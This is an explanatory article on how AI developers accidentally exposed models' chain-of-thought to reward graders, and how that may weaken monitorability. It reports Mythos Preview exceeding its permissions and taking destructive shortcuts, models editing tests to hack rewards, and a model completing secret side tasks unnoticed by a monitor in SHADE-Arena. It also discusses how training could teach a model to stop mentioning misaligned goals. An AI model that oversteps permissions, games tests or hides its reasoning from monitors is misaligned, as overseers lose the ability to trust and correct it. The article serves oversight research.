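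Anthropic avoids this by using the monitor to find faulty environments and then repairing them. For example, if a model learns that it can edit the tests, staff can block access to them without making the reward depend on whether the model's reasoning mentions the edits. The company treats its training monitor and alignment audits as a held-out test. When they reveal a problem, staff build a separate evaluation to develop a fix, and train on data that differs from both the held-out test and the new evaluation.

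Anthropic also added training environments after early internal users saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts. These environments reward the model for avoiding such behaviour but not for completing the task. An ordinary task reward would have given the model an incentive to take the same shortcuts less visibly.

If staff repair environments to fix the hacks that a monitor finds, training still rewards the hacks that the monitor cannot find. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises this concern about any selection against observed hacks. Repairs should create less pressure towards undetected hacks than a direct penalty does, though, because a good repair also blocks versions of the hack that the monitor would have missed.

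OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Monitorability here means how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

### Reasoning graded by mistake

Keeping the reasoning away from graders is a simple rule, but a large training run uses many environments with their own reward code, and each can break it. The companies have disclosed several cases:

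| Model | Amount of training affected | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | no figure | unclear priorities within Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% of samples, near the end | technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% of episodes | another technical error, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | graders had access by accident |

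In Mythos Preview's case, the error exposed the reasoning to the reward code, and in some cases to a preference model, in office tasks, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The reasoning did not necessarily change the score. A program that looks for a number at the end of the output might ignore the reasoning, while a preference model could easily respond to its tone.

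Redwood Research argues that an audit of 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only 1%. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning and tests whether the reward changes. This would show whether the reasoning affects the score, as well as whether the grader can see it.

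#### Looking for an effect

Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It ran one test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was probably not relying on a hidden code in its wording. But the test cannot detect considerations that the model leaves out of its reasoning.

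SHADE-Arena addresses that question more directly. It tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among outputs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8%, compared with almost 0% for earlier models. Greater general ability could explain the increase. Opus 4.6 is not a clean baseline either, because its training had the same error.

OpenAI investigated its own case in more detail. Redwood Research staff reviewed a draft of the findings and published their assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no easily measurable difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and found that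 the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The review accepts that a large effect is unlikely but explains how a small, important one could go unnoticed. If 0.1% of the affected outputs mention a misaligned goal, and graders lower the reward only for those, the penalty applies to 15 outputs in a million across the whole run. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

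Even weak pressure can add up over a large training run. Redwood Research guesses that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5% of it would be 150 billion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the score for 1% of those, the unwanted training signal would affect 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out a 1% rate of changed scores, because two graders without access might disagree about 3% of the time just because their instructions differ.

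OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than the accidental grading of any released model. The experiments did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. Rare statements about goals might change at a different rate, so the review recommends experiments on those too.

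The review says OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. It gives perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. These are personal judgements, but more informative than a statement that no effect was found, because they distinguish a broad loss of monitorability from the loss of a few important sentences.

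### When scoring the reasoning may be worthwhile

The main argument for response-only grading is that a grader that never receives the reasoning cannot reward a policy for misleading reasoning. It also leaves the policy free to explore unusual methods, which is why DeepSeek-AI left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained. But R1-Zero's reasoning switched between languages, which made it harder for people to read and check.

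A language reward is less risky than a penalty for stating bad intentions. "I will edit the tests" and "I will fix the program" are both in English and earn the same language reward, so the reward gives the policy no direct incentive to conceal a hack. Training measures that ignore meaning can still have side effects. AISI found that a KL penalty on the reasoning made models describe their hacks less often. Developers who use a language reward should check what else it changes.

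DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that R1 still reasons too much about simple questions. A length penalty can address this without anyone grading the content of the reasoning, but it may remove useful steps as well as text that a monitor would need.

The safety argument depends on who reads the reasoning. OpenAI can hide the original text from users and show them a summary. DeepSeek-AI released its models for anyone to download, so it cannot require the people who run them to do the same. That may be a good reason for an open-weight developer to grade the reasoning for harmful content, though this makes the reasoning safer to read and possibly less informative about the model.

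Withholding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it from training pressure. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning, so Mythos Preview could have inherited the effects of that grading even though it was trained under a newer policy of withholding reasoning from graders. Anthropic also selected some of this supervised data using filters that had access to the reasoning.

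Rewards on responses can also affect the reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that this effect matters more in Claude models than the accidental grading of their reasoning, because the models sometimes think in the response and may not distinguish strongly between reasoning and response. If so, Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models largely because training on responses has carried over to it. This is a guess, but AISI's result with a KL penalty on code alone is consistent with it.

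### Comparing runs that keep changing

None of these accounts compares its reasoning model with one trained on the same prompts and rewards to answer without reasoning first. The nearest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.5 on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on both after stage 3 (62.1 and 75.6) but higher on both after stage 4. This fits the finding from the matched experiments that reasoning helps chat most when training rewards chat responses. But the two models also differed in training data and preference training, so the final gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

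Developers can change the training setup even within a single run, which makes the results harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's use of "wait" rose sharply after step 8,000, which *DeepSeek-R1* presents as evidence that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. At step 8,200, however, the developers doubled the maximum output length to about 65,500 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The larger limit may have contributed to the extra reflection. Similarly, the hacking rate of OpenAI's model fell after staff fixed the environments, so the declines do not show that the model had become less inclined to hack.

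Developers also choose what to disclose. OpenAI left the scale of its reinforcement learning out of its report on accidental grading because the figure is commercially sensitive, although outsiders would need it most to judge a weak effect. Redwood Research considers the report reasonable if readers trust OpenAI's unexplained assurances, but not at all convincing if they assume the company selected evidence to reassure them. Anthropic also removed some commercially sensitive details from its public risk report.

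Developers that have reported no accidental training on their models' reasoning may have avoided it, or may not have looked for it. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for such errors, it praised OpenAI for apparently preventing them. OpenAI later reported that it had made them too, and that it learned of this only after building a system to search past runs.

Shared tests would make developers' accounts easier to compare. OpenAI has released datasets and code for measuring monitorability and added results to the system cards of earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Other developers can run much of the suite, but some evaluations depend on private or restricted data.
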